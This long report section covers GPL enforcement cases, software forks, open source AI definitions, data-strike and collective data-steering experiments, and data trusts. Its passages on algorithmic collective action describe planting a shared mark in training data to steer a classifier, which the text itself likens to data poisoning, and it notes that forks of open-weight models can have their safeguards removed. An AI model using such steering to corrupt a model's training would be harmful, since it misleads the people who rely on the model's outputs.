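The FSF asked contributors to many of its programs to sign over their copyrights so that it could sue for infringement itself. Most of Linux's 20,000 or more contributors kept their copyrights or left them with their employers, so thousands of people and companies can sue, but nobody represents them all.

Most disputes end privately. In one of the earliest, Steve Jobs's company NeXT built on the Free Software Foundation's compiler and wanted to keep the part it had written closed, but it gave in and released the code. The foundation's lawyer, Eben Moglen, wrote in 2001 that he had enforced the GPL dozens of times in nearly ten years without going to court. Advocacy groups still usually resolve disputes without litigation, according to the National Law Review.

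Some of these requests had large effects. After programmers found Linux in a Linksys router in 2003, pressure from the FSF and others led the company to release the source code. Volunteers used it to start OpenWrt, a replacement operating system that now runs on many brands of router. The FSF later sued Linksys's owner, Cisco, over continuing violations. In a 2009 settlement, Cisco agreed to donate to the FSF and appoint a director to oversee compliance at Linksys.

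German courts were the first to enforce the GPL. In 2004 Harald Welte, who had written part of Linux's firewall, won an injunction against the router maker Sitecom from the Munich court that later ruled for GEMA. He won against D-Link in Frankfurt two years later. By then his volunteer project, gpl-violations.org, had counted about 100 successful cases.

The first American suits concerned BusyBox, a small set of tools that manufacturers put in routers and televisions. Two of its developers sued Monsoon Multimedia in 2007, and the company settled within weeks. Suits against other companies, including Verizon, followed. The settlements typically required the company to publish the code, appoint a compliance officer and pay an undisclosed sum. In 2009 Software Freedom Conservancy, a New York non-profit that supports free software projects, joined one of the developers in suing Best Buy, Samsung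 and a dozen other companies. One defendant, Westinghouse Digital, stopped defending itself. The judge ordered it to stop distributing BusyBox, pay $90,000 in damages and hand over its remaining infringing televisions for donation to charity.

Rob Landley, one of the 2007 plaintiffs, later complained that the lawsuits had produced no code worth adding to BusyBox. He then developed Toybox, a similar set of tools under a permissive licence, which Google adopted for Android. This is the problem of substitutes again, since enforcement is strong only when replacing the program costs more than complying. Replacing BusyBox was much cheaper than replacing Linux would be.

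In 2015 the Linux developer Christoph Hellwig, with funding from the Conservancy, sued the software company VMware in Hamburg. He lost because he hadn't shown precisely enough which of his lines VMware had used, and an appeal failed in 2019. VMware then said it would remove the disputed code. Another Linux developer, Patrick McHardy, pursued many companies in German courts for money. His colleagues on the firewall project suspended him in 2016, and the next year leading Linux developers promised violators a chance to fix a first mistake. The Conservancy and the FSF had already published principles that put compliance ahead of payment.

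This evidence doesn't give a success rate. Moglen and Welte counted their successes, but no foundation seems to publish the outcome of every complaint it receives. Many violations probably go unnoticed, because finding one requires taking a device apart or analysing its software.

### Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio

In March 2018 the Conservancy bought a Vizio television that ran on Linux and found no source code with it. Vizio promised to supply the code by the end of the year. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad* describes what followed, relying largely on the Conservancy's complaint. Vizio sent six versions, none of which would fully compile, and the Conservancy answered each with a detailed report. Vizio last wrote in January 2020 and then ignored six more approaches. The Conservancy bought three more models in July 2021, found no source code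 with those either, and sued in October.

The Conservancy sued Vizio as a customer, not as a copyright owner. It argues that the GPL is a contract as well as a copyright licence, and that buyers of the product are "third-party beneficiaries", who can enforce a contract they didn't sign because the parties meant it to benefit them. If a man pays a builder to mend his mother's roof, for example, she may be able to sue if it still leaks. The legal commentary *SFC v Vizio Complaint* (2021) observes that the Conservancy presents the GPL as a classic contract based on exchange. This approach avoids the problem that defeated Hellwig, because a customer has to prove that they bought the product, not who wrote which lines of code.

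Software Freedom Conservancy's *Current Status of Vizio Case* explains that the complaint seeks "specific performance" instead of money. This is an order to do exactly what the contract requires, which here means handing over the code.

Vizio moved the case to federal court and argued that copyright law overrode the contract claim. In May 2022 Judge Josephine Staton sent it back to the California court. She reasoned that copyright law gives nobody a right to receive source code, so a promise to provide it is separate from copyright. In December 2023 the state judge, Sandy Leal, also refused to end the case. But Vizio could cite the FSF, which wrote the GPL and had publicly stated that only copyright holders could enforce it. The Conservancy's own Bradley Kühn had once written much the same. The FSF's current director, Zoe Kooyman, supports the lawsuit, but a contract's meaning depends partly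 on what its drafters intended at the time.

On 4 December 2025 Judge Leal tentatively ruled for the Conservancy on a simpler ground. Vizio's televisions had a menu offering source code on request, and a Conservancy employee, Paul Visscher, had asked for it. According to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025), she thought this had created a direct contract between Vizio and the Conservancy. But in February 2026 she found that the parties still disagreed about who had made the request and when, and left the question to a jury, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*. She also left the jury to resolve the disputed evidence on whether ordinary buyers can enforce the GPL.

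In between, on 23 December, Vizio won a narrower point. In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), Judge Leal of Orange County Superior Court held that GPLv2 requires Vizio to share code that people can change and use elsewhere, but not to let them reinstall altered code on the television in a way that keeps it working properly. The Conservancy replied that it had never claimed the television must keep working, only that buyers should get the installation scripts. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, welcomed the ruling, though he also thought Vizio had been wrong to withhold the source code. The argument dates from the 2000s, when the TiVo video recorder ran Linux but would not start if its owner had changed the software. The FSF wrote version 3 of the GPL partly to forbid this in consumer products, but Linux stayed on version 2. Corbet (2026) points out in *GPLv2 and installation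 requirements* that the Vizio case has reopened the debate over whether the older licence covers the keys needed to install modified software.

The court postponed a January 2026 trial because an older case needed the time (Kühn, 2026, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*). It then rescheduled the trial for 10 August. That date seems to have slipped too, since Software Freedom Conservancy's case page later gave the trial date as "late 2026". The Conservancy's news page listed no verdict by 25 November, and no other report of one has appeared. The Conservancy expects a decision three to six months after the trial ends, so the case will probably run into 2027 even without an appeal.

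Vizio has a financial reason to keep control of its software. In 2022 its advertising and data business made a gross profit of nearly $300 million, compared with $15 million from selling televisions. The source code might help outsiders study or remove the software that tracks what people watch. But some of that software may be Vizio's own work, and the court may have to decide at trial how much of it the GPL covers.

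A win for the Conservancy would mainly bring information, namely source code. It could also give millions of people a right that only programmers have had until now. Samsung, LG and Roku televisions also run on Linux, and *A TV Open-Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard* (Washington, 2026) raises the same possibility for cars. After such a win, an AI developer that sold a home speaker running Linux would owe its buyers the source code for Linux, but not for the model on its servers.

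The case also shows how little one foundation can do at once. In the summer of 2026 the Conservancy raised about $276,000, partly for a dispute with the 3D printer maker Bambu Lab, and used some of it to hire a full-time litigator.

### Forks

A foundation can also put pressure on a company without suing it. Open source licences let anyone copy a program and develop their own version, called a fork. If a company puts its next release under a more restrictive licence, users can fork the last open one. A foundation gives the fork a set of rules and a neutral owner for its name, so that competing companies are willing to pay for the same code.

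Three companies changed their licences to stop competitors from selling their software as a service. Each gained a fork.

| Software | Licence change | Fork | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch (search) | January 2021 | OpenSearch, led by Amazon; at the Linux Foundation from September 2024 | Added an open source option in August 2024 |
| Terraform (sets up cloud servers) | August 2023 | OpenTofu, led by several smaller companies; at the Linux Foundation from September 2023 | Kept the new licence; IBM bought the company for $6.4 billion |
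| Redis (fast database) | March 2024 | Valkey, backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle; at the Linux Foundation from the start | Added an open source option in May 2025 |

The Linux Foundation, an industry association that hosts hundreds of projects, announced Valkey eight days after Redis changed its licence. Most users could switch to it with little work, and Amazon priced its Valkey service 20% to 33% below its Redis service. Redis's chief executive, Rowan Trollope, later conceded that the licence change had damaged the company's relationship with its community.

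OpenTofu also gave users a free alternative that could encrypt sensitive files, a feature Terraform users had requested for years. But its backers were much smaller than Amazon, and HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, never reversed the change. HashiCorp's lawyers accused OpenTofu of copying newly restricted code, which the project denied. The company's new owner evidently found the competition tolerable.

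These cases suggest that a fork works best when a very large company backs it, though three cases are too few to prove much. Elastic reopened its code a month before OpenSearch joined the foundation, so foundation hosting can't explain that decision. Elastic's founder said that the restrictive licence had worked, because Amazon no longer sold a product under Elastic's name. Some of the world's largest companies also benefited from the forks. Redis had changed its licence because cloud providers made money from its software without paying, and with Valkey they could continue to do so.

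### Could a foundation fork a frontier model?

Outsiders can't fork a closed model because they have no copy of it, but they can fork an open-weight one. In 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to answer questions that Chinese censorship had blocked. A foundation could host a model like this, and under a standard open source licence the original developer couldn't take it back.

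Keeping the fork up to date would be much harder. A few dozen programmers can keep a database competitive, and Valkey released a substantially faster version within six months, but a model improves mainly through new training, which needs computing power that no foundation owns. Suppose an open-weight model is four months behind the best closed ones when its developer stops publishing. If a foundation can't train a successor, its fork will be 16 months behind a year later. Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with a small amount of extra training, would close part of that gap.

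The threat of a fork can discourage a developer from adding restrictions to a model it has already released, but it gives outsiders hardly any influence over the developer's next model. The freedom to fork also lets people remove safeguards, and a foundation that hosted forks would have to decide whether to allow those versions.

### Doe v. GitHub

Individual programmers, rather than a foundation, brought the best-known legal challenge over AI and open source code. In November 2022, several anonymous programmers filed a proposed class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, GitHub's assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the largest site for sharing code, and Copilot originally ran on an OpenAI model trained on public code.

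The programmers relied mainly on a US law against removing copyright information, such as the author's name and the licence terms. Suing for copyright infringement would have meant registering their code and arguing about fair use. The law sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. The complaint guessed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one offending suggestion, and counted three violations in each. That makes 3.6 million violations, or $9 billion at the minimum rate. The potential damages gave the programmers more leverage from this claim than from their others.

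In mid-2024 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim because the programmers hadn't shown that Copilot reproduced their code identically. He noted that the study they cited found Copilot rarely produced memorised code in ordinary use. He let them appeal to the Ninth Circuit on whether the claim requires identical copies before the rest of the case went ahead.

An identical-copy rule would be easy to evade, because an assistant could change one variable name and leave out the author's credit. Without one, though, almost every loose imitation that lacked a notice might cost $2,500. Requiring copies to be very close, but not necessarily identical, would be more sensible than either.

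The programmers suing GitHub kept a claim that it had broken the terms of their open source licences. The claim treats a licence as a contract, as the Conservancy does in its case against Vizio. But contract claims normally compensate for loss, which is hard to show when the code is free. An order to credit authors would suit these programmers better, and it would change GitHub's conduct.

Software Freedom Conservancy chose a boycott and started a campaign called Give Up GitHub in 2022. In late 2026 it was still urging programmers on its home page to leave, citing GitHub's position on a Californian AI transparency law. The campaign has made little visible difference to GitHub, which has well over 100 million accounts. Leaving also doesn't keep code out of training sets, because AI developers can collect public code from any other site.

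### What counts as open source AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has maintained the accepted definition of open source software since 1998. In October 2024 it published a definition of open source AI, which requires developers to release a model's weights, its code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't have to release the data itself.

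Supporters of this compromise argue that some data, such as medical records, can't legally be published. Critics, including Kühn, think a system without its data isn't open source at all. The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes, which helps explain the disagreement. The weights are enough for someone who wants to make a model write better poetry, but removing every pirated book requires the training data. The critics' version would be far more useful to the writers and programmers whose work is in the data.

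The OSI has little power to enforce either version. It has said that Meta's Llama models aren't open source, because their licence restricts some uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. Meta kept using the label. A definition has more influence when a regulator uses something like it. The EU's AI Act excuses some open source models from certain documentation duties, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines say that a model whose licence limits user numbers doesn't qualify.

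### Who pays for the foundations

AI developers have also handed some of their projects to a foundation. In June 2025 Google gave the Linux Foundation its Agent2Agent protocol, a set of rules that lets AI agents from different companies work together. In December Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools and data, to a new Agentic AI Foundation within the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and the payments company Block contributed projects too, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined as leading members.

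A shared protocol saves work, as a collecting society's licence does, because each AI application and tool has to support only one standard. But the company that controls the standard could favour its own products or, like Redis, change the licence. Under the foundation, Anthropic can't do either alone, and engineers from rival companies can help maintain the protocol.

One objection is that the companies a foundation might need to restrain also fund it. The Linux Foundation took in close to $300 million in 2024, over 40% of it from membership fees and donations. In 2016 it stopped individual members from electing directors to its board, shortly after Karen Sandler, the Conservancy's director, said she would stand. The Linux Foundation doesn't sue companies that violate Linux's licence, many of which could be its members. The Conservancy does, and it said at the time that it had lost corporate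 sponsors because of the VMware lawsuit. It now depends heavily on individual donors, who it says keep it "unbeholden to corporate interests" (FOSS Force (2022)). Its winter fundraising target for 2026 was $468,014, less than 0.2% of the Linux Foundation's 2024 income.

Company money doesn't always decide the outcome. The OSI also takes corporate sponsorship, but it rejected Meta's use of the term "open source". The Linux Foundation's members compete with each other, so each has a reason to stop the others from taking over a protocol, which probably protects small companies that build on it.

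That protection depends on the members disagreeing. If all the large developers wanted a protocol that kept fewer records of what an agent had done, users would have no vote to stop them. Anyone could fork the protocol and restore the record-keeping, but the fork would be of little use unless the major AI models supported it.

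## Experiments: what happens when people withhold or coordinate data

Software Freedom Conservancy's campaign against GitHub seems to have persuaded few programmers to leave, so it can't show what would happen if a third of them left, or if every newspaper blocked AI developers from its website. Researchers have tried to answer such questions by removing data from a training set, retraining the model and measuring how much worse it gets.

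### Data strikes

In a data strike, people stop supplying the data that improves a service but may keep using the service. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated one with a million ratings that 6,040 people had given to films on the recommendation site MovieLens. They deleted the ratings of a random group, trained a recommender on the rest, and repeated this 250 times for each of 16 group sizes, from 0.01% of users to 99%. They tested the recommender on ratings it had not seen. If a user had liked 20 of those films, they counted how many of the 20 were in the recommender's top 20 for her.

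With everyone's data, the recommender found 77.4% of the films people liked. Ranking films by their average rating, without personalisation, found about 76%, because MovieLens users like most of the films they rate. A strike by 30% of users cut the score to 76.7%, removing half of what personalisation had added. A strike by 37.5% left the recommender no better than an algorithm from 1999. Such small differences can be worth a lot of money, since Netflix has credited its personalised recommendations with about $1 billion in revenue.

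A boycott, in which people stop using the service altogether, did far more damage. When 30% of users left, the score fell to 53.9%. Losing 30% of the audience would by itself bring 77.4% down to about 54%, so nearly all of the damage came from lost customers rather than lost data.

Strikes also worked less well against a bigger company. With 20 million ratings instead of one million, a 30% strike destroyed 37% of the benefit of personalisation. Most of that loss fell on the strikers, who all saw the same unpersonalised list. The other users lost only 4% of the benefit, compared with 25% in the smaller dataset, and it would have taken a strike by 77% of users to make them lose 25%. The more users a company has, the more likely it is that someone who stayed has the same tastes as someone who left.

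Groups with unusual tastes were harder to replace. When half of the horror fans went on strike, the recommender's score for the other horror fans fell about seven times as much as for everyone else. These losses were small, about a quarter of one per cent, but they suggest a group can do the most damage in the area it knows best.

Vincent, Hecht and Sen thought a 30% strike was realistic because surveys in Europe and the United States found that 28% to 35% of consumers had boycotted a product or chosen one for political reasons. But those people weren't all acting against the same company at the same time. A 30% strike at Netflix would have meant about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike?*, and at ChatGPT it would now mean about 360 million weekly users.

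A strike against a chatbot would probably also achieve less than one against a recommender. A recommender needs a person's own ratings to serve that person well, but a chatbot can answer questions from people it has no data on. The simulation assumed that the company deleted the strikers' old ratings and retrained without them. As *Data Leverage* (2020) points out, the effect of a strike depends on whether regulation can force companies to retrain or delete their models.

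People could also give their data to a competitor of the leading company. Vincent and Hecht (2021) call this conscious data contribution in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?* It doesn't require the leading company to delete anything, and it takes advantage of diminishing returns. In the invented bargaining example, 100,000 extra works add about 23 times as much value to a model trained on 10,000 works as to one trained on 900,000.

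### Steering a model with coordinated data

People can also keep supplying data but change it in a coordinated way, which computer scientists call algorithmic collective action. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the basic theory. Suppose freelancers upload résumés to a job platform, which uses them to train a classifier that assigns each résumé to a category such as "web developer". A fraction α of the freelancers agree to put the same harmless mark in their résumés and choose the same category. The platform then trains on a mixture of altered and ordinary résumés.

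The group's success, written S(α), is the probability that the trained classifier puts a randomly chosen résumé in the group's category once it carries the mark. The critical mass is the smallest α that reaches a given level of success. Hardt and colleagues proved that success is at least:

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × Δ × ξ − ε / (1 − ε)

Here ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already carry the mark. Δ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how strongly those résumés point to a different category, and ε measures how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one.

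Suppose one ordinary résumé in 1,000 carries the mark, Δ has its worst value of 1, and the classifier is perfect, so ε is 0. A group with 1% of the data is guaranteed a success rate of at least 1 − 99 × 0.001, or about 90%. If one ordinary résumé in ten carried the mark, the group would need half the data for the same guarantee. A tiny group can therefore succeed if the mark is rare enough in everyone else's data.

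Hardt and colleagues tested whether a group could steer a model by coordinating changes to its members' data. Using nearly 30,000 real résumés, they trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to predict skills in information technology. When members could change both the text and the category of their résumés, fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés were enough for consistent success. When they could change only the text, they needed about a tenth of the résumés in the chosen category, and they still couldn't reliably make that category the model's top answer. Better-trained models were easier to steer.

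They also added a version of Olson's free-rider problem. If joining costs *c* and non-members still get a share γ of the benefit, joining is worthwhile only when the collective's success rate, S(α), is greater than *c* / (1 − γ). With a cost of 0.2 and non-members getting half the benefit, joining is worthwhile once success passes 40%. If non-members get 90% of the benefit, joining is never worthwhile, because success would have to pass 200%. A mark mainly helps the people who use it, so free riding may be less of a problem here than in a strike.

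Users can also coordinate their data to influence recommender systems. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation with an industry-scale music recommender in which a group of users all added the same song to their playlists. The system recommended the song more often, and its recommendations to other users hardly changed.

Larger platforms may even be easier to steer, according to *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025). A group has to estimate what everyone else's data looks like, which it can do by pooling its members' data. One per cent of users is 100 people on a platform of 10,000 and 10,000 people on a platform of a million, and the larger group's estimates have a margin of error about ten times smaller. Growth may therefore expose a company to people who coordinate their data, even though it protects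 the company against people who withhold theirs.

Steering has serious drawbacks for the bodies in this report. Most of these results come from models that choose from a short list of categories, and a chatbot is much harder to steer. Steering is also mathematically close to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model by tampering with its training data. A developer could filter out the altered data. A society or trust that organised a campaign might break the platform's terms or harm people who rely on the results, such as employers reading the résumé categories. Steering also changes only one narrow behaviour and gives the group no say over the rest of the model.

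### Several groups at once

A real platform could face many campaigns at once. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, repeated the résumé experiment with two groups, each with its own mark and its own category. In some cases, a group that succeeded almost every time alone succeeded only about 25% of the time once the second group joined in, although neither meant to harm the other.

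Poor coordination also makes a group less effective. Karan and Vincent (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, found that a group twice as large as another could do worse if its members' data had four times as much noise. A collecting society that signs up members by default might end up with a large group with noisy data.

*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when any number of groups try to influence a model through their data. Suppose four groups each control 10% of the data. If they want the same result, they have the influence of one group with 40%. If their goals are unrelated, each has only the influence of its own 10%. If they attach different categories to the same mark, they cancel each other out. In simulations with four groups that together held 40% of the data, the guaranteed success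 rate averaged 97% when groups of similar size agreed, and was close to zero when they wanted different things.

The researchers then tested 30 set-ups on artificial data and 30 on US census data, training two kinds of classifier in each. Actual success fell below the guarantee in only two of the 120 tests, but in 17 of the 60 set-ups the guarantee was too weak to be useful.

 Battiloro and colleagues also cite evidence that privacy-protecting training methods, which limit the influence of any one person's record, can make collective action harder.

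### Models trained without the disputed text

Two experiments published in 2025 suggest that copyright owners have less collective power over AI developers than OpenAI's statement to a House of Lords committee implies. OpenAI told the committee in late 2023 that it would be impossible to train leading AI models without copyrighted material.

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text that was out of copyright or openly licensed. It came from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, Wikipedia, old books and code. They used it to train two models, each with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One model trained on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on two trillion.

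The smaller run beat older models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks. It did especially well on coding and factual knowledge but worse on common sense, such as choosing the most likely ending to a short scene. Kandpal and colleagues note that one of these common-sense tests depends heavily on personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sports, which rarely carry an open licence.

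They also trained smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on several datasets under identical conditions. The model trained on FineWeb, a filtered collection of ordinary web pages, did best on most tests, while the model trained on openly licensed text did best on science and scholarship. So the disputed text still helped, but mostly in particular areas.

Openly licensed text is also scarce. Even the one-trillion-token run repeated some sources up to six times, and the larger run repeated some up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a model of about the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat the models from both runs on most benchmarks. Nobody has shown that open text could support a run that long, let alone a frontier model.

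Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every page whose site was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025. To simulate all news publishers doing the same, they then removed pages from 1,158 news publishers as well. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the resulting data, using 100 billion tokens for each.

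| Training data | Share of text removed | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | None | 42.5% |
| Without sites that block AI crawlers | 8% | 42.8% |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers | About 12% | 42.6% |

The model without the blocked pages scored slightly higher only because it gained five points on one test. On the other nine it was about 0.3 points behind, and the difference is tiny either way.

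One reason is that blocking doesn't remove all the copies. Passages matching *New York Times* articles appeared in 0.354% of documents before the filtering and 0.267% afterwards, because other sites had republished them. Songwriters have the same problem with fan sites that show their lyrics. The model trained without the blocked pages answered 27.5% of questions about specific *Times* stories correctly, compared with 28.9% for the model trained with them.

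Medical text was the exception. In a training run of 1.7 trillion tokens, adding back blocked medical sites raised the score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding back news or science sites changed these scores by about a point at most. The medical sites made little difference in a shorter run, so their value may grow with more training.

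### What books are worth

Books are a harder case because they offer long, edited text that is difficult to find elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) and found that books and web pages were among the most useful sources. A 2024 study of copyrighted material in Norwegian models found that books and newspapers tended to improve performance, but fiction seemed to make it worse. The study's tests probably reward factual knowledge more than good prose, so the fiction result is limited evidence of how useful novels are for training.

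In *Kadrey v. Meta*, which 13 authors lost in 2025, Meta argued that the authors' individual books had no economic value as training data. Its expert calculated that a single book changed a model's benchmark scores by less than 0.06%, which was no different from noise. But in an internal message made public in the case, a Meta manager called the pirate library LibGen essential for matching the best models. Both claims can be true, as the bargaining example showed.

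Judge Chhabria wrote that if copyrighted works were as necessary as the companies claimed, the companies would find a way to pay for them. He nevertheless refused to count lost licence fees for AI training as harm to the authors, because that would assume they had a right to the fees. So even good evidence that books improve a model won't necessarily help authors in court. It also gives them little leverage outside court if a developer can buy and scan printed copies, as Anthropic did.

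### Synthetic data, reinforcement learning and new human work

Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, meaning text written by another model. Synthetic data made up about 40% of the main training mixture for Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, which did well for its size, especially in mathematics. However, the models that wrote this text were themselves trained on human writing, and Microsoft used human-written web pages and books as starting points for generating it.

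Reinforcement learning, which has a model try many answers and reinforces the ones that succeed, can further reduce the need for human examples. In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without human-written solutions. A program checked its answers, and its score on a demanding American mathematics contest rose from about 16% to over 70%. But the base model had already trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens of text, much of it human writing, and a program can't check a poem or legal advice as easily as a mathematical answer.

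Training only on synthetic text can also degrade a model. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose rare information and eventually produce nonsense. Other researchers found that this largely stops if developers keep the original human data and add the synthetic text to it. Old human writing is therefore very valuable, but developers already have it.

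Developers still pay for some new human work. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, which organises people to write and label training data, although Meta was also hiring Scale's chief executive. These workers make things to order that developers can't copy from the web, such as expert solutions to difficult problems and judgements of which answer is better. They might bargain more effectively than novelists, though a developer can often hire someone else with the same skills.

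As of late 2026, no frontier developer seems to have published an experiment that removes new human writing from its training data and reports how much worse the model performs. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. These summaries list the kinds of source but don't have to show how much each one improves the model. The evidence suggests that frontier models depend heavily on existing human writing, but how much they depend on each year's new writing is unknown.

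### Who has something hard to replace

Results from the experiments on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters may not carry over to frontier models, which are far larger. Larger models retain more of their training data. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 36% of the questions about *Times* articles correctly, compared with 24% for a half-billion-parameter version. A large model might therefore lose more if a source disappeared, but a developer with more data also has more substitutes.

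Fan and colleagues also tested the effect of replacing data more than the effect of having less of it. They trained their models on only 100 billion tokens from a collection of several trillion, so when they removed 12% of the pages, the models trained on others instead. A developer that uses all the text it can find would have no other pages to use. Multiple-choice tests also measure little of style or originality, where novelists and journalists might matter more. Even a gap of one or two points may be commercially important when several companies are competing for the lead.

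With those cautions, news publishers seem to have little power to weaken a model by withholding articles from training. They may have more power over chatbots that look up current news, but none of these experiments tested that. Programmers who have already released their code under permissive licences have given up most of their power to withhold it. Bloggers and hobby writers produce text that openly licensed collections lack, but they are scattered and developers have already copied much of their work.

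Speakers of smaller languages are in a better position because there is less text to replace theirs. People with specialised knowledge, especially in medicine, are also in a better position, although the medical pages Fan and colleagues tested came from published websites. Hospital records are private and probably even harder to replace, but nobody has measured how much a frontier model would gain from them.

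## Pilot projects: data trusts and data cooperatives

Hospital records may be among the hardest data for an AI developer to replace, and a data trust is one way for patients to control them together. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, suggested data trusts in a newspaper article in 2016. Ten years later, no data trust seems to have negotiated with a frontier developer on behalf of a large group of people, although cooperatives and workers' groups with similar aims have made more progress.

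### How a trust works

Trusts began in England about 700 years ago, partly as a way to protect the land of crusaders. A knight would put his land in a friend's name so the friend could run it for the knight's family. The common law treated the friend as the owner, so he could keep the land for himself. A separate court, the court of equity, made him use it for the family. In today's terms, the knight was the settlor (the person who puts something into trust), the friend was the trustee, and the family were the beneficiaries.

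A trustee owes the beneficiaries a fiduciary duty, so she must act loyally in their interests and not her own. This is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. A trustee can take a salary, but she can't otherwise profit from the trust, and if the beneficiaries sue, she has to show that she was loyal and prudent. A court can also supervise her.

In 2019 the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence turned the idea of a data trust into a detailed proposal in *Bottom-up data Trusts*. People would pool their rights over their data, so the members would usually be both settlors and beneficiaries. Independent trustees would negotiate with companies according to the terms the trust had set.

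An AI developer couldn't be the trustee of its own users' data, because its duty to them would conflict with its duty to its shareholders. In "Bottom-up Data Trusts", Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence make the same objection to the law professor Jack Balkin's proposal to give online companies limited fiduciary duties to their users. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes.

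### Why data is awkward trust property

A trustee who holds land can keep other people off it, but if she holds a copy of someone's shopping history, the supermarket can go on using its own copy. English courts have also been reluctant to treat information as property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1978), a court held that a student who took an advance copy of an exam paper had not stolen the information in it. In 2019 the lawyers advising the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, concluded that data could not be the subject of a legal trust and suggested using contracts or a company instead.

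Delacroix and Lawrence replied that the trustees would hold rights over data, not the data itself. Trustees often manage bank accounts, where they hold a right to payment from the bank rather than banknotes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their data, including the rights to get a copy of it (access), to have a company delete it (erasure) and to move it to another service (portability). Trustees could hold these rights in much the same way. Delacroix and Lawrence also argue that a contract can't easily reproduce a court's power to supervise trustees.

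The reply seems right, but a trust's power is limited by the rights its members put into it. The right to data portability covers only data that a person has provided, and only if the company relies on her consent or a contract to use it. A company can refuse to erase data if it has an overriding legitimate interest in keeping it. It's also unclear whether the right to erasure covers anything a model has learned from the data.

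Some data concerns more than one person. A woman who gives a trust her genome also reveals a lot about her brother, who may not want to join. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest that a parent could put genetic data into a family trust for the benefit of her children. The trustee would then owe a duty to the relatives, but they would not have a veto.

### Mandates

People could instead give an organisation a mandate, as songwriters do with a collecting society, and keep their data rights. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people mandate a non-profit to complain to a regulator, go to court and, where national law allows, claim compensation. It doesn't mention the rights of access, erasure or portability. In 2019, Delacroix and Lawrence concluded that people couldn't delegate those three rights without a change in the law. In practice, regulators in Britain and the EU have accepted that a representative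 can make an access request with the person's authority, so people can delegate more than that conclusion suggests.

Such a mandate gives an organisation less bargaining power than GEMA's exclusive mandates do. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 states that people can't waive their GDPR rights, so a member can always make her own deal with a developer. If the developer offers each member a free subscription in return for her data, the organisation can advise her to refuse but can't stop her.

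### Should trusts compete?

Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different aims. One might try to earn as much money as possible, another might give data to medical researchers, and a third might share very little. People who disagree about AI could join different trusts and switch when their views changed, which would give trustees a reason to perform well.

It would also divide their leverage, as in the invented bargaining example with ten competing societies. Delacroix and Lawrence expect a popular trust to gain influence as it grows, and suggest that specialised trusts could negotiate with larger ones to combine data. But if members mostly join the trust that matches their values, the trusts that refuse to deal with AI developers will hold only some of the data, and the developers will buy from the others.

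Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledge that recruiting members is difficult. They worry that trusts might help only people who already know a lot about data, and they consider enrolling everyone in a publicly funded default trust, as some countries do with workplace pensions. Members would get regular reminders that they could leave. They admit that this is paternalistic. Newton-Rex's experience with an opt-out scheme suggests that many people would also never realise they had joined.

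They also leave open who would pay for the trustees and their liability insurance. They raise public funding as one possibility, on the grounds that trustees would provide a service comparable to a doctor's.

### The first pilots

The Open Data Institute ran three data trust pilots between December 2018 and the end of March 2019 with money from the British government. One covered sharing video and audio from wildlife sites to reduce illegal trade in animals, another covered food waste, and the third covered parking, electric car charging and energy use in the London borough of Greenwich. The participants were mainly organisations that wanted to share data, not members of the public who wanted to bargain over it. None set up a working trust.

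According to Pinsent Masons, which advised on two of the pilots, the ODI reported "huge demand" from organisations around the world to explore data trusts. That is weak evidence, because exploring an idea at a government's expense costs an organisation very little.

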